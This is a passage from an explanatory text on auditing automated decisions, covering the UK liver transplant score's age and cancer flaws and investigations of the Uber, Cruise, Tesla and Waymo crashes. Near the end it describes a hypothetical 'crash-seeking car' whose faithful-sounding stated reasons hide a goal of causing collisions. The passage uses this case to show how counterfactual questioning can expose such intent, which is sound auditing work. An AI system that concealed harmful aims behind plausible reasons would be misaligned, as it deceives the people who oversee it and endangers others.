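| | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Years gained | Years credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 3 years | 33 years | 30 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Patient aged 60 | 1 year | 13 years | 12 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient would gain 18 more years than the older one but gets half the score. If she too had only a year to live without a transplant, they would both score 4, even though she would gain 32 years and he would gain 12. When both patients are sure to live at least five years with a new liver, their ranking depends only on how long they would survive without it.

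Real patients come close to this. About 85% survive five years after a transplant, so the first integral is near its maximum for almost everyone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, meaning how soon a patient would die without a transplant, even though its designers adopted it to account for survival after the transplant.

A 2024 modelling study measured the effect on different age groups. It combined synthetic data with the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, and calculated what the score would predict for each patient. The medians, in days, were as follows.

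| | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The age groups differed by 26 days in predicted survival with a transplant and by 598 days without one. Yet their disease was equally severe by the measure that British doctors used before 2018, with a median score of 56 in both groups. Many younger patients had to become severely ill before they scored high enough for a likely offer, while some older patients could score that high when their disease was still too mild to qualify for a transplant. The American and continental European systems that the researchers used for comparison favoured neither group.

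The best defence of the ranking is the change in deaths since the scheme began. More livers have gone to older patients and fewer to younger ones, death rates have evened out across the age range, and fewer people have died after a short time on the list. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones at the same level of disease, a system that aims to prevent deaths on the waiting list should put them first. The ranking is much harder to defend as a way of maximising the years of life gained.

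In 2015 a patient group warned the scheme's designers that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain, and that young adults had not yet had the chance to build careers and families. The designers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) discusses the limit as one of the scheme's weaknesses but, according to Narayanan and colleagues, doesn't mention that it disadvantages younger patients.

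### One patient's audit

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, discovered by accident that the score existed and would determine her place in the queue. The *Financial Times* reported her story in a November 2023 investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues recount. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not override it. When she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand.

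Then she found a web app that calculates the score, built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. She could enter different values and see how strongly age affected the result. This was a black-box audit of counterfactuals about the model, and she needed neither the code nor statistical training. Narayanan and colleagues argue that such an audit is often enough for a patient who cares about only one case.

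She could not learn from the app whether the predictions were accurate, or how often people like her received a liver. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 by other routes.

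Those 133 transplants show that Trivedi's claim was false if he meant it literally. They don't show that younger patients had a fair chance, because the reply left out how many people of that age were waiting and how many livers the score had allocated to everyone else. The 285 are even weaker evidence of a fair chance, since those patients weren't chosen using the score. The reply does correct the impression that a young adult with a low score had no hope of a transplant.

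Public descriptions of the scheme highlight its list of inputs. Narayanan and colleagues think this emphasis is misplaced, because the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness. A reader who sees "age" and "bilirubin" on the list cannot tell that the scheme gives no weight to a thirtieth year of survival.

### Patients who scored worse because they had cancer

Another flaw affected people with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues compared predictions for patients who were alike except that some had cancer. The model for survival without a transplant predicted that the patients with cancer would live longer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so cancer moved them down the queue. In the scheme's first three years, excluding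 a suspension because of Covid, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

The flaw was hard to see in the formulas because there were separate models for patients with and without cancer. Each has the form

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\,r}$$

where $S_0(t)$ is a baseline survival curve for a reference patient and *r* is the patient's risk relative to that person. Suppose the baseline chance of surviving a year is 70% in the model for patients without cancer and 85% in the model for those with it. A patient whose test results double the risk in both models then has a 49% chance without cancer and a 72% chance with it. An auditor who read only the weights on each input would find nothing odd, because worse blood tests and larger tumours could raise the risk within each model just as a doctor would expect. The absurdity appears only when the auditor runs the same patient through both.

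The reason the two models disagreed is less certain. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a technical paper from November 2021, shows that the patients with cancer were older, with a median age of 58 against 53, so youth was not the reason. But they were healthier in other respects. Only 4% were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 17% of the others, and their median level of bilirubin, which builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 against 57. The models include both measures, but they may have missed related differences that nobody recorded.

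The baseline curves were also unreliable. The cancer model was based on only 660 patients. Few patients, with or without cancer, were still waiting after two years, yet the models had to predict survival for five years. The curves changed a great deal depending on which year's patients were the reference group.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, transplant specialists in Leeds and London, defended the scheme in a 2023 reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. A reader's summary of the exchange, posted beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, gives two of their points: that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The first point could justify giving some patients with cancer a lower priority, but it wouldn't make it reasonable to predict that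 a cancer diagnosis prolongs life. An auditor should object to a wrong prediction even when it happens to produce a tolerable ranking.

### Why records of survival can mislead

Narayanan and colleagues compare the cancer flaw to a pneumonia model that the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues helped make a standard example. The model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications than other patients. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the model.

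A hypothetical example shows why using it would have been dangerous. Suppose 8% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, but only 4% would die in intensive care, and 6% of other patients die on ordinary wards. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 4% for them and 6% for everyone else. A model that learns these figures is perfectly calibrated. But if a hospital uses the model to decide who can do without intensive care, it will move patients with asthma to ordinary wards, where 8% of them will die instead of 4%.

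The model estimates how many patients with asthma die under the treatment hospitals give them now. The hospital needs to know how many would die if it treated them differently, which is a counterfactual about the world. If every patient with asthma received intensive care, no amount of extra data from the same hospitals would provide that estimate, because the records would never show what happens to a patient who doesn't receive it.

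The liver score faces the same difficulty in predicting survival without a transplant. The records come from years when doctors generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need, so people often left the waiting list just as their risk of dying became high. Suppose 40 of 100 patients would die within a year without a transplant. Doctors recognise 30 of them in time and give them livers, and the other ten die. An analyst who dropped the transplanted patients would count ten deaths among 70 people, a risk of 14%, when the true risk without a transplant was 40%.

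For the original score, the statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to patients who had not received a transplant but resembled those who had. In the example, only one in four of the sickest patients stayed on the list, so each of the ten would count as four people. That gives the correct figure of 40 deaths among 100 patients. But the method works only if the recorded inputs identify who was sickest. If surgeons acted on something they saw at the bedside but never entered in the register, the weights cannot fully account for it.

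The 2021 analysis that selected inputs for revised models left out these weights. It also replaced the baseline curves, which were based on little data beyond two years, with curves estimated partly from other registries. An auditor can therefore check predictions of survival after a transplant against thousands of outcomes, but has no comparable way to check the predictions of survival without one, which determine most of the ranking. The Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the estimates of benefit inaccurate, whereas Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients do survive longer without a transplant.

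### Changes to the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant had noticed the shortage of offers to patients with cancer before the letter appeared in *The Lancet*. Its monitoring committee raised concerns, and in November 2019 its Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working unit to examine an update. The unit compared 14 simulations of how livers would have been allocated in the scheme's first full financial year. It looked at deaths and removals from the list, total years of life, and how often a patient with cancer ranked first. One member, Ian Rowe, also co-wrote the letter, so the audit was partly the work of an insider.

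The revised estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. They were introduced in response to the cancer problem and kept the five-year limit. A separate change later helped some younger adults by giving priority, outside the score, to people whose long-term liver disease suddenly leads to organ failure. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says these patients are often young adults and that 70% used to die within 28 days.

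A formal review of the whole scheme followed. In 2025 patient charities asked the review to reconsider the weight given to age (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). They also asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for it to be published in a form that patients could understand. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. In its later *Response to the NLOS review*, it welcomed two of the review's recommendations, to score patients by need and to stop using age as an "unadjusted variable".

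The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still includes age and ranks patients by the difference between the two predictions. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the score as part of the current system.

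Removing age might not remove the disadvantage to younger patients, because other inputs may carry some of the same information. Narayanan and colleagues prefer collecting better data or adjusting the ranking so that the ages of recipients match a distribution that society considers fair. They admit that dropping age might be easier to defend to people outside the field.

### Is a patient owed an explanation or a justification?

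Meredith eventually got a reasonable explanation of her low score, but it did not address whether an older patient ought to come first. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people subject to automated decisions have a stronger claim to a justification than to an explanation. In their terms, an explanation should supply *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, and a justification should supply *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the action.

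Their argument about organ allocation can be set out in four steps.

1. A patient who is refused an organ needs to know whether the refusal was morally acceptable.
2. An account of how the program reached its result doesn't settle this.
3. For many complex models, nobody can give a faithful account of that kind anyway.
4. People can still assess the reasons for and against the resulting distribution of organs, so patients should have a right to a justification.

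They support the second step by imagining a simple, transparent organ allocation program that weighs all the right factors but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Fully understanding this program would only make people trust it less. They also point out that doctors trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, because trials and regulators have shown that it is effective.

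Babic and colleagues test the idea on Tom, who is 57th in a queue of 100 people for a kidney. The first 50 are all White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 are all Black patients in their twenties in good health. They find it hard to see how Tom's place could be justified. They consider the defence that a fair coin produced the order, but think that chance is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. They leave open how much a justification should depend on the fairness of the procedure and how much on who gets the organs.

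The five-year limit strongly supports their distinction. The designers used five years because they had the data. That explains the choice completely and honestly, but it gives Meredith no reason to accept the consequences. Better tools for explaining models would not have helped her, because everything she objected to was already visible.

But the liver score also exposes a weakness in their argument. Babic and colleagues compare a justification to an appeal, in which a higher court normally asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and doesn't investigate what really moved the judge. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a web page introducing the scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant justifies it by saying that the liver should go to the patient who will benefit most. Most people would consider that an excellent reason, so a reviewer who assessed only its quality would have approved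 the score. Discovering that the justification was unfaithful required an explanation of the calculation, which showed that "benefit" stops at five years and that the ranking mostly follows need.

Babic and colleagues have a partial answer. They require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, and they would examine its results as well as its stated aims. The results did alert the monitoring committee to a possible problem, because few patients with cancer were getting offers. But this could have been the right outcome if those patients gained little from a transplant. Somebody had to examine the models to learn that the cause was a mistaken prediction and to correct it.

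The liver score is also easier to explain than the cases that worry them most. It consists of ordinary regression models, and they accept that simple models can be understood and recommend using them for critical decisions. The patient charities evidently wanted both kinds of answer, because they asked for a clear account of the calculation and a review of the weight it gives to age.

Many people think that a scarce liver should go to whoever will die soonest without it. That view could still justify the ranking, although the system's designers didn't emphasise it, and the review's proposal to score patients by need would make it the official aim. Meredith could then no longer complain that the system ignores most of the years she could gain, because it would no longer be meant to count them. She could still argue, as the patient group did in 2015, that someone who has lived only 31 years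 has a stronger claim than someone who has lived 60.

She could also question the predictions. The people ahead of Tom in his queue are at least in worse health, but the older patients in the Edinburgh data were no more severely ill than the younger ones. Putting the older patients first on grounds of need is justified only if they would die much sooner, and the evidence for that comes from the waiting-list records that are hardest to check.

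## Self-driving car crashes and the records they leave

The UK's liver program scores each patient once for every liver on offer, but a self-driving car revises its predictions many times a second, so whether it hits somebody depends on a long series of small decisions rather than a single one. Winfield's rescue robot also revised its predictions, every half second, and the reason it dithered was clear only from the whole episode. Some crashes on public roads have left much fuller records, and people dispute who should be able to read them and what a better driver would have done.

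### How a driving system picks a path

A typical self-driving car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software combines the readings into a picture of nearby objects, estimates what each one is and how it is moving, and predicts where it may go. A planner then compares possible paths and picks one with a low expected penalty for collisions, delay and discomfort. A moment later, the software repeats the process with new readings.

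Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes the mathematical model that she thinks such cars most likely use, a partially observed Markov decision process. The car never knows the state of the road for certain, so it keeps a probability for each state the road might be in and updates these after every observation. If $b(s)$ is the probability of state *s*, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action *a* in that state, including later costs, the best action is the one with the lowest value of

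$$\sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)$$

Suppose the planner gives a pedestrian on the kerb a 2% chance of stepping out. Keeping the same speed carries no penalty if she stays where she is and a penalty of 1,000 if she steps out, so the expected penalty is 20. Slowing down carries a penalty of 5 for the delay and another 100 if she steps out, so the expected penalty is 7 and the car slows down. If the planner had given her a 0.5% chance, the expected penalty would be 5 for keeping the same speed and 5.5 for slowing down, so the car would keep its speed. Roff adds that exact solutions take too much computation in complicated settings, so engineers use approximations, and nobody can then guarantee that the car picks the best action.

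This differs greatly from the surveys that ask whether a car should kill its passenger or two children. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers points out that situations with only two possible outcomes, killing A or killing B, are a tiny and improbable share of those a car might be in. A planner therefore seldom compares two people's chances as the robot in *I, Robot* did. Philip Koopman, an engineer, also doubts that a car in a crisis will know anyone's age or profession. William Widen, a law professor, is less reassured, because he has seen a university system that let the user give each pedestrian any risk weighting.

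Learner drivers are taught to slow down on a narrow street in case something suddenly appears, and Kuipers thinks this is better advice than philosophers give. He calls the moments when a driver can take this precaution "upstream decision points". An auditor who studies only the last second before a crash will miss them.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's log. The table below follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*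 (2019).

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternates between the two paths above |
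| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, but system holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

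The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions and partly from a "goal" that depended on its type. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. But every time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so a newly relabelled object usually had no apparent motion. The system gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last second and a half the system predicted that she would either stay still outside the car's path or travel parallel to it.

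Labelling her a pedestrian would have helped only partly. The system assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, though it could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross if it kept the label long enough. Koopman warns in the roundtable that a learned classifier measures how closely an object resembles the people in its training data. His team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in high-visibility clothing.

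Other rules delayed the braking. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a crash would require deceleration greater than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

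A car that keeps within these limits needs about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so Uber's had to begin braking roughly 2.1 seconds before it reached Herzberg. A correct prediction at 2.6 seconds, when the system first labelled her a bicycle, would have been early enough. At 1.2 seconds the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's limits, but it might have done so by braking harder. The police estimated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and the logged speeds put it about 22 metres from her. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at well under 39 mph.

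### What the log explained

The car's log shows that its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. She becomes visible on the dashboard video only about two seconds before it, so anyone with just the video might have concluded that she came out of the dark too late for the system to do anything. The log also records no sensor or system failures, which means the software was working as designed.

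Finding out why they built it that way requires documents and interviews. NTSB investigators learned that Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car missed her in 17, usually because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace, so 17 is probably an overestimate.

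The way Uber ran its tests also contributed to the crash. Less than five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), and its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The remaining operator looked down towards her phone 23 times in about the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

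The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It also found that long lapses of attention are a typical effect of relying on automation, and that Uber had done too little to prevent them. The agency does not assign fault, so the order in which it lists causes is not a ranking of blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

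Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is a counterfactual about the model, so the company could test it by replaying the recorded sensor data through the new program. Researchers have begun to study such counterfactuals in driving software more formally. Herzberg would almost certainly have lived with four seconds of braking, though that is a counterfactual about the world.

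### When the company holds the record

Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of data and replayed the sensor output at their request. Two later cases went less smoothly.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misread the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

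Cruise had video of all this. The next day its staff met regulators and played the footage, but did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that the employees had expected regulators to see the dragging in the video, and that a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that it had seen only the part up to the first stop, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to federal regulators. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

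The Cruise car's record was undisputed, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* the parties argued about whether a record still existed. In 2019 a Tesla was running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran past the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the data that the car had sent to Tesla just after the crash. Tesla said for years that it could not find any. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer and showed that the upload had happened. Tesla blamed a mistake and denied hiding anything.

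In August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Without the specialist, the jury would have had much less evidence of what Autopilot did that night, though the verdict is not a finding that Tesla hid the data.

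### A black box for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store time-stamped sensor readings and internal states. They called it "ethical" because accountability depends on it, though it would not need to contain any moral reasoning. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots. Under the draft, each record starts with details identifying the robot and the people responsible for it, followed by time-stamped entries on things such as its motors, sensors, battery level and decisions.

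The RoboTIPS project developed mock accident investigations to find out whether investigators could use such a record. Volunteers play the witnesses and the investigating team. In one scenario, an elderly person who lives with an assistance robot falls at home, and the team tries to combine the robot's data with witness interviews to work out what happened and why. Investigators need both because sensor logs don't record what the person thought the robot was about to do.

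The recorders that the law now requires in cars are much more limited. New cars in the European Union must have an event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data from around a crash. US rules specify what such a device must store if a manufacturer fits one. A United Nations regulation requires a second log for automated lane-keeping systems, which records when the system turned on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. An investigator can use this log to tell whether the human or the software was driving, but not why the software took the path it did.

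In the Tempe crash, Volvo's factory-fitted modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact. NTSB investigators found that most of it duplicated Uber's log and that the two agreed on the car's motion. The Volvo data alone would have shown a car that hardly slowed down and a driver who braked too late. Only Uber's log contained the changing labels and the lost tracking history, and Uber kept that log because it was still developing the system. A recorder like the one Winfield and Jirotka propose would capture that kind of detail routinely. Some newer driving models also write out reasons for what they do, and a black box could store those too, but a stored reason may not reflect how the model made its decision.

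### Would a human have hit the child faster?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had come out from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

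The difference matters because the energy of an impact rises with the square of speed. At 14 mph the car would have had more than five times the energy it had at 6 mph. But nobody can repeat the crash with a human driver, so the 14 mph figure is a counterfactual about the world that depends on the model used to estimate it.

Waymo's post does not name the model or show the calculation. The model is probably NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents an imaginary driver who is sober, never looks away, and takes longer to react when the signs of danger build up slowly. Waymo (2022) introduced it with two papers, one on how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent and one on using an attentive driver as a benchmark. According to The Robot Report, when Waymo simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, this driver prevented 62% of them and Waymo's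 own system prevented 75%.

This standard is demanding in one respect, because real drivers are sometimes distracted by their phones, and an average driver might have hit the child at more than 14 mph. Its weakness is that the "same situation" puts the human in the same place at the same speed, so the comparison covers only what happens after the child appears.

The two impact speeds imply that the car starts braking slightly earlier than the human, which is a believable advantage for a machine. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, a human who starts about 0.3 seconds later than the car hits the child at 14 mph instead of 6.

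An impact at 14 mph is consistent with a human driver who takes one second to start braking after the child appears about 9 metres ahead. The same driver would have hit the child at about 8 mph if approaching at 15 mph, and would have stopped more than half a metre short of the child if approaching at 13 mph. Slowing down by 4 mph beforehand would therefore have done more for the child than the machine's faster reaction did. A model of reaction times cannot show whether an attentive person would have been going that slowly, because that depends on how people drive past schools.

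Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation that covers this earlier choice. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the investigation aims to determine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. This includes examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones and whether it keeps to posted speed limits.

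The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car's speed of 17 mph was legal there, but a car at that speed covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds, so it had only just left the slower zone. The report does not give its speed at the boundary. It confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so for now Waymo is the only source for the "under 6 mph" figure.

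The agencies also describe the street differently. According to NHTSA's summary, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB found from school and car video that five cars were queued at a stop sign, and that the child got out of the last one and crossed in front of it. A line of cars letting children out beside a school is a clearer warning to slow down than one badly parked SUV. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. A later Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's January investigation but no result.

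### Pricing a precaution

American courts have a well-known test for whether someone should have taken more care. The Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, who stated it in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, makes a precaution due when

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose computing this for automated systems. They would compare a car with a reasonable automated car instead of a human driver, because a machine may predict some dangers better than people do and read social cues worse.

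In their main example a ball rolls into a quiet residential street. A speeding car continues, and kills the child who runs after the ball. Stopping for the ball would have raised the cost of the car's trip from 9,000 to 37,000, counting delay and discomfort, so the burden is 28,000. For the losses they use American averages of $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a crash that hurts nobody. Three seconds before the collision, they suppose, there is a 60% chance of death, a 25% chance of serious injury and a 15% chance of no accident. Then

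$$P \times L = 0.60 \times 1{,}869{,}000 + 0.25 \times 162{,}000 + 0.15 \times 7{,}100 = 1{,}162{,}965$$

This is over 40 times the burden, so the car should have stopped. (Charging $7,100 for no accident at all looks like a slip, but it hardly affects the total.)

The result depends on applying the formula three seconds before the accident. One second earlier, in the same example, the predicted chance of an accident is zero. *P* × *L* is then at most 7,100, well below 28,000, so the car is not at fault under the formula. Kraus and colleagues reject that moment because the car cannot yet predict the accident, and they reject two seconds because it can no longer avoid it. Their reasons are sensible, but how early a car should predict an accident is often what is in dispute. Uber's system predicted no collision with Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before impact, so judged by its own probabilities,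 it had no reason to brake sooner. Using a reasonable car's predictions avoids this absurd result, but someone must first decide how early a reasonable car can predict an accident.

Moving the calculation to one second before impact creates a different problem. The child's death is then certain, so *P* × *L* is at its highest, but braking no longer helps. The formula should use how much the precaution reduces *P*, just as the rescue robot should have compared each person's chances with and without a rescue.

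The timing isn't always decisive. In a second example, the ball rolls onto a busy highway, where stopping suddenly would probably cause a crash from behind. Kraus and colleagues put the burden at 1,878,000, slightly more than even the 1,869,000 for a certain death. The verdict therefore depends on the estimated burden, and lowering that estimate by less than 1% could reverse it.

The same test can be applied to the Santa Monica case with invented but plausible figures. Slowing from 17 to 13 mph along 60 metres of queuing cars takes about 2.4 extra seconds, which costs just over one cent at $20 an hour. If the loss is a serious injury at $162,000, the test requires slowing down if doing so prevents at least one such injury in every 12 million passes. It might not prevent that many on an average street at an average hour, but it very probably would outside a school at half past eight, with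 children climbing out of cars. As with Sarah's 11%, the probability depends on the reference class, and a court would have to choose one before using the formula.

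## Questioning a car's software with "what if" scenarios

The Hand formula tests for carelessness. The law usually punishes a driver who meant to crash more heavily than one who was careless, and lawyers cross-examine drivers partly to find out whether they meant to crash. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing the equivalent for software by working out what a car would have done in situations that never arose.

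In their example, a self-driving car is at a junction without the right of way. It detects that another car is signalling a right turn, and pulls out. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car was at fault, but how serious the fault was depends on why it pulled out.

Judson and colleagues consider three cars that would all have pulled out. A reasonable car drives carefully but relies on the other car's signal, as people commonly do. An impatient car keeps going regardless of the risk. A crash-seeking car takes any chance to hit another vehicle without flagrantly breaking traffic laws, perhaps as part of insurance fraud.

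The reasonable car and the crash-seeking car could give the same reason, that going straight ahead would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. The reason could even be true of both, because a crash-seeking car that detects no opportunity to crash drives on, and its "goal" may be a collision at the next junction. So a stated reason can be faithful and still too vague to tell the two cars apart.

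Two questions about other situations do separate the three cars:

| | Could another signal have made it wait? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable car | Yes | No |
| Impatient car | No | No |
| Crash-seeking car | No | Yes |

The reasonable car pulled out because of the signal, so without one it would have given way. If it had arrived first, it would have had no reason to wait. The impatient car would have gone in every case. The crash-seeking car would also have gone without a signal, but if it had arrived first, it would have waited to lure the other car into crossing in front of it. If an investigator learns that the car would have given way without a signal, the second question is unnecessary, because only the reasonable car would have done that.

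### From the record to a formula

Judson and colleagues call their method CLEAR, short for "counterfactual-guided logic exploration and abstraction refinement", and wrote a tool named soid to carry it out. An invented program with three rules shows how it works.

1. If the other car is more than 20 metres away, move.
2. Otherwise, if it is signalling right, move.
3. Otherwise, wait.

Suppose the decision record shows the other car 12 metres away and signalling right at the moment the investigator chooses to examine. The investigator writes the record as logical constraints, here *d* = 12 and *s* = right, and then relaxes some of them. To find out whether the signal mattered, the investigator keeps the distance at 12 metres and lets the signal be left, right or none. The tool then excludes the combination that actually occurred, so the answer covers only alternatives.

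*Symbolic execution* turns the program into a formula. An ordinary run uses particular numbers and follows one path through the code. A symbolic run leaves *d* and *s* as unknowns, follows every path they allow, and notes the conditions for each. For the three rules, this gives

$$(d>20 \land \text{move}) \;\lor\; (d\le 20 \land s=\text{right} \land \text{move}) \;\lor\; (d\le 20 \land s\ne\text{right} \land \text{wait})$$

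where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". At 12 metres the first path is impossible, so the tool drops it. This pruning matters in real programs, which can have a vast number of paths.

Finally, the tool adds the behaviour in question, "wait", and passes everything to an *SMT solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Here it might return *s* = left, meaning the car would have waited if the other car had signalled left. The investigator adds this to a list of established facts and uses it to choose the next question. The investigator decides when to stop and how much blame the facts justify.

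The method distinguishes "might" questions from "would" questions. Let φ(*x*) be true of the situations the investigator permits, *F*(*x*) of the one that actually occurred, Π(*x*, *a*) when the program takes action *a* in situation *x*, and β(*a*) when that action is the behaviour in question. Then

$$\text{might:}\quad \exists x, a:\; \varphi(x) \land \lnot F(x) \land \Pi(x,a) \land \beta(a)$$

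$$\text{would:}\quad \forall x, a:\; \big(\varphi(x) \land \lnot F(x) \land \Pi(x,a)\big) \rightarrow \beta(a)$$

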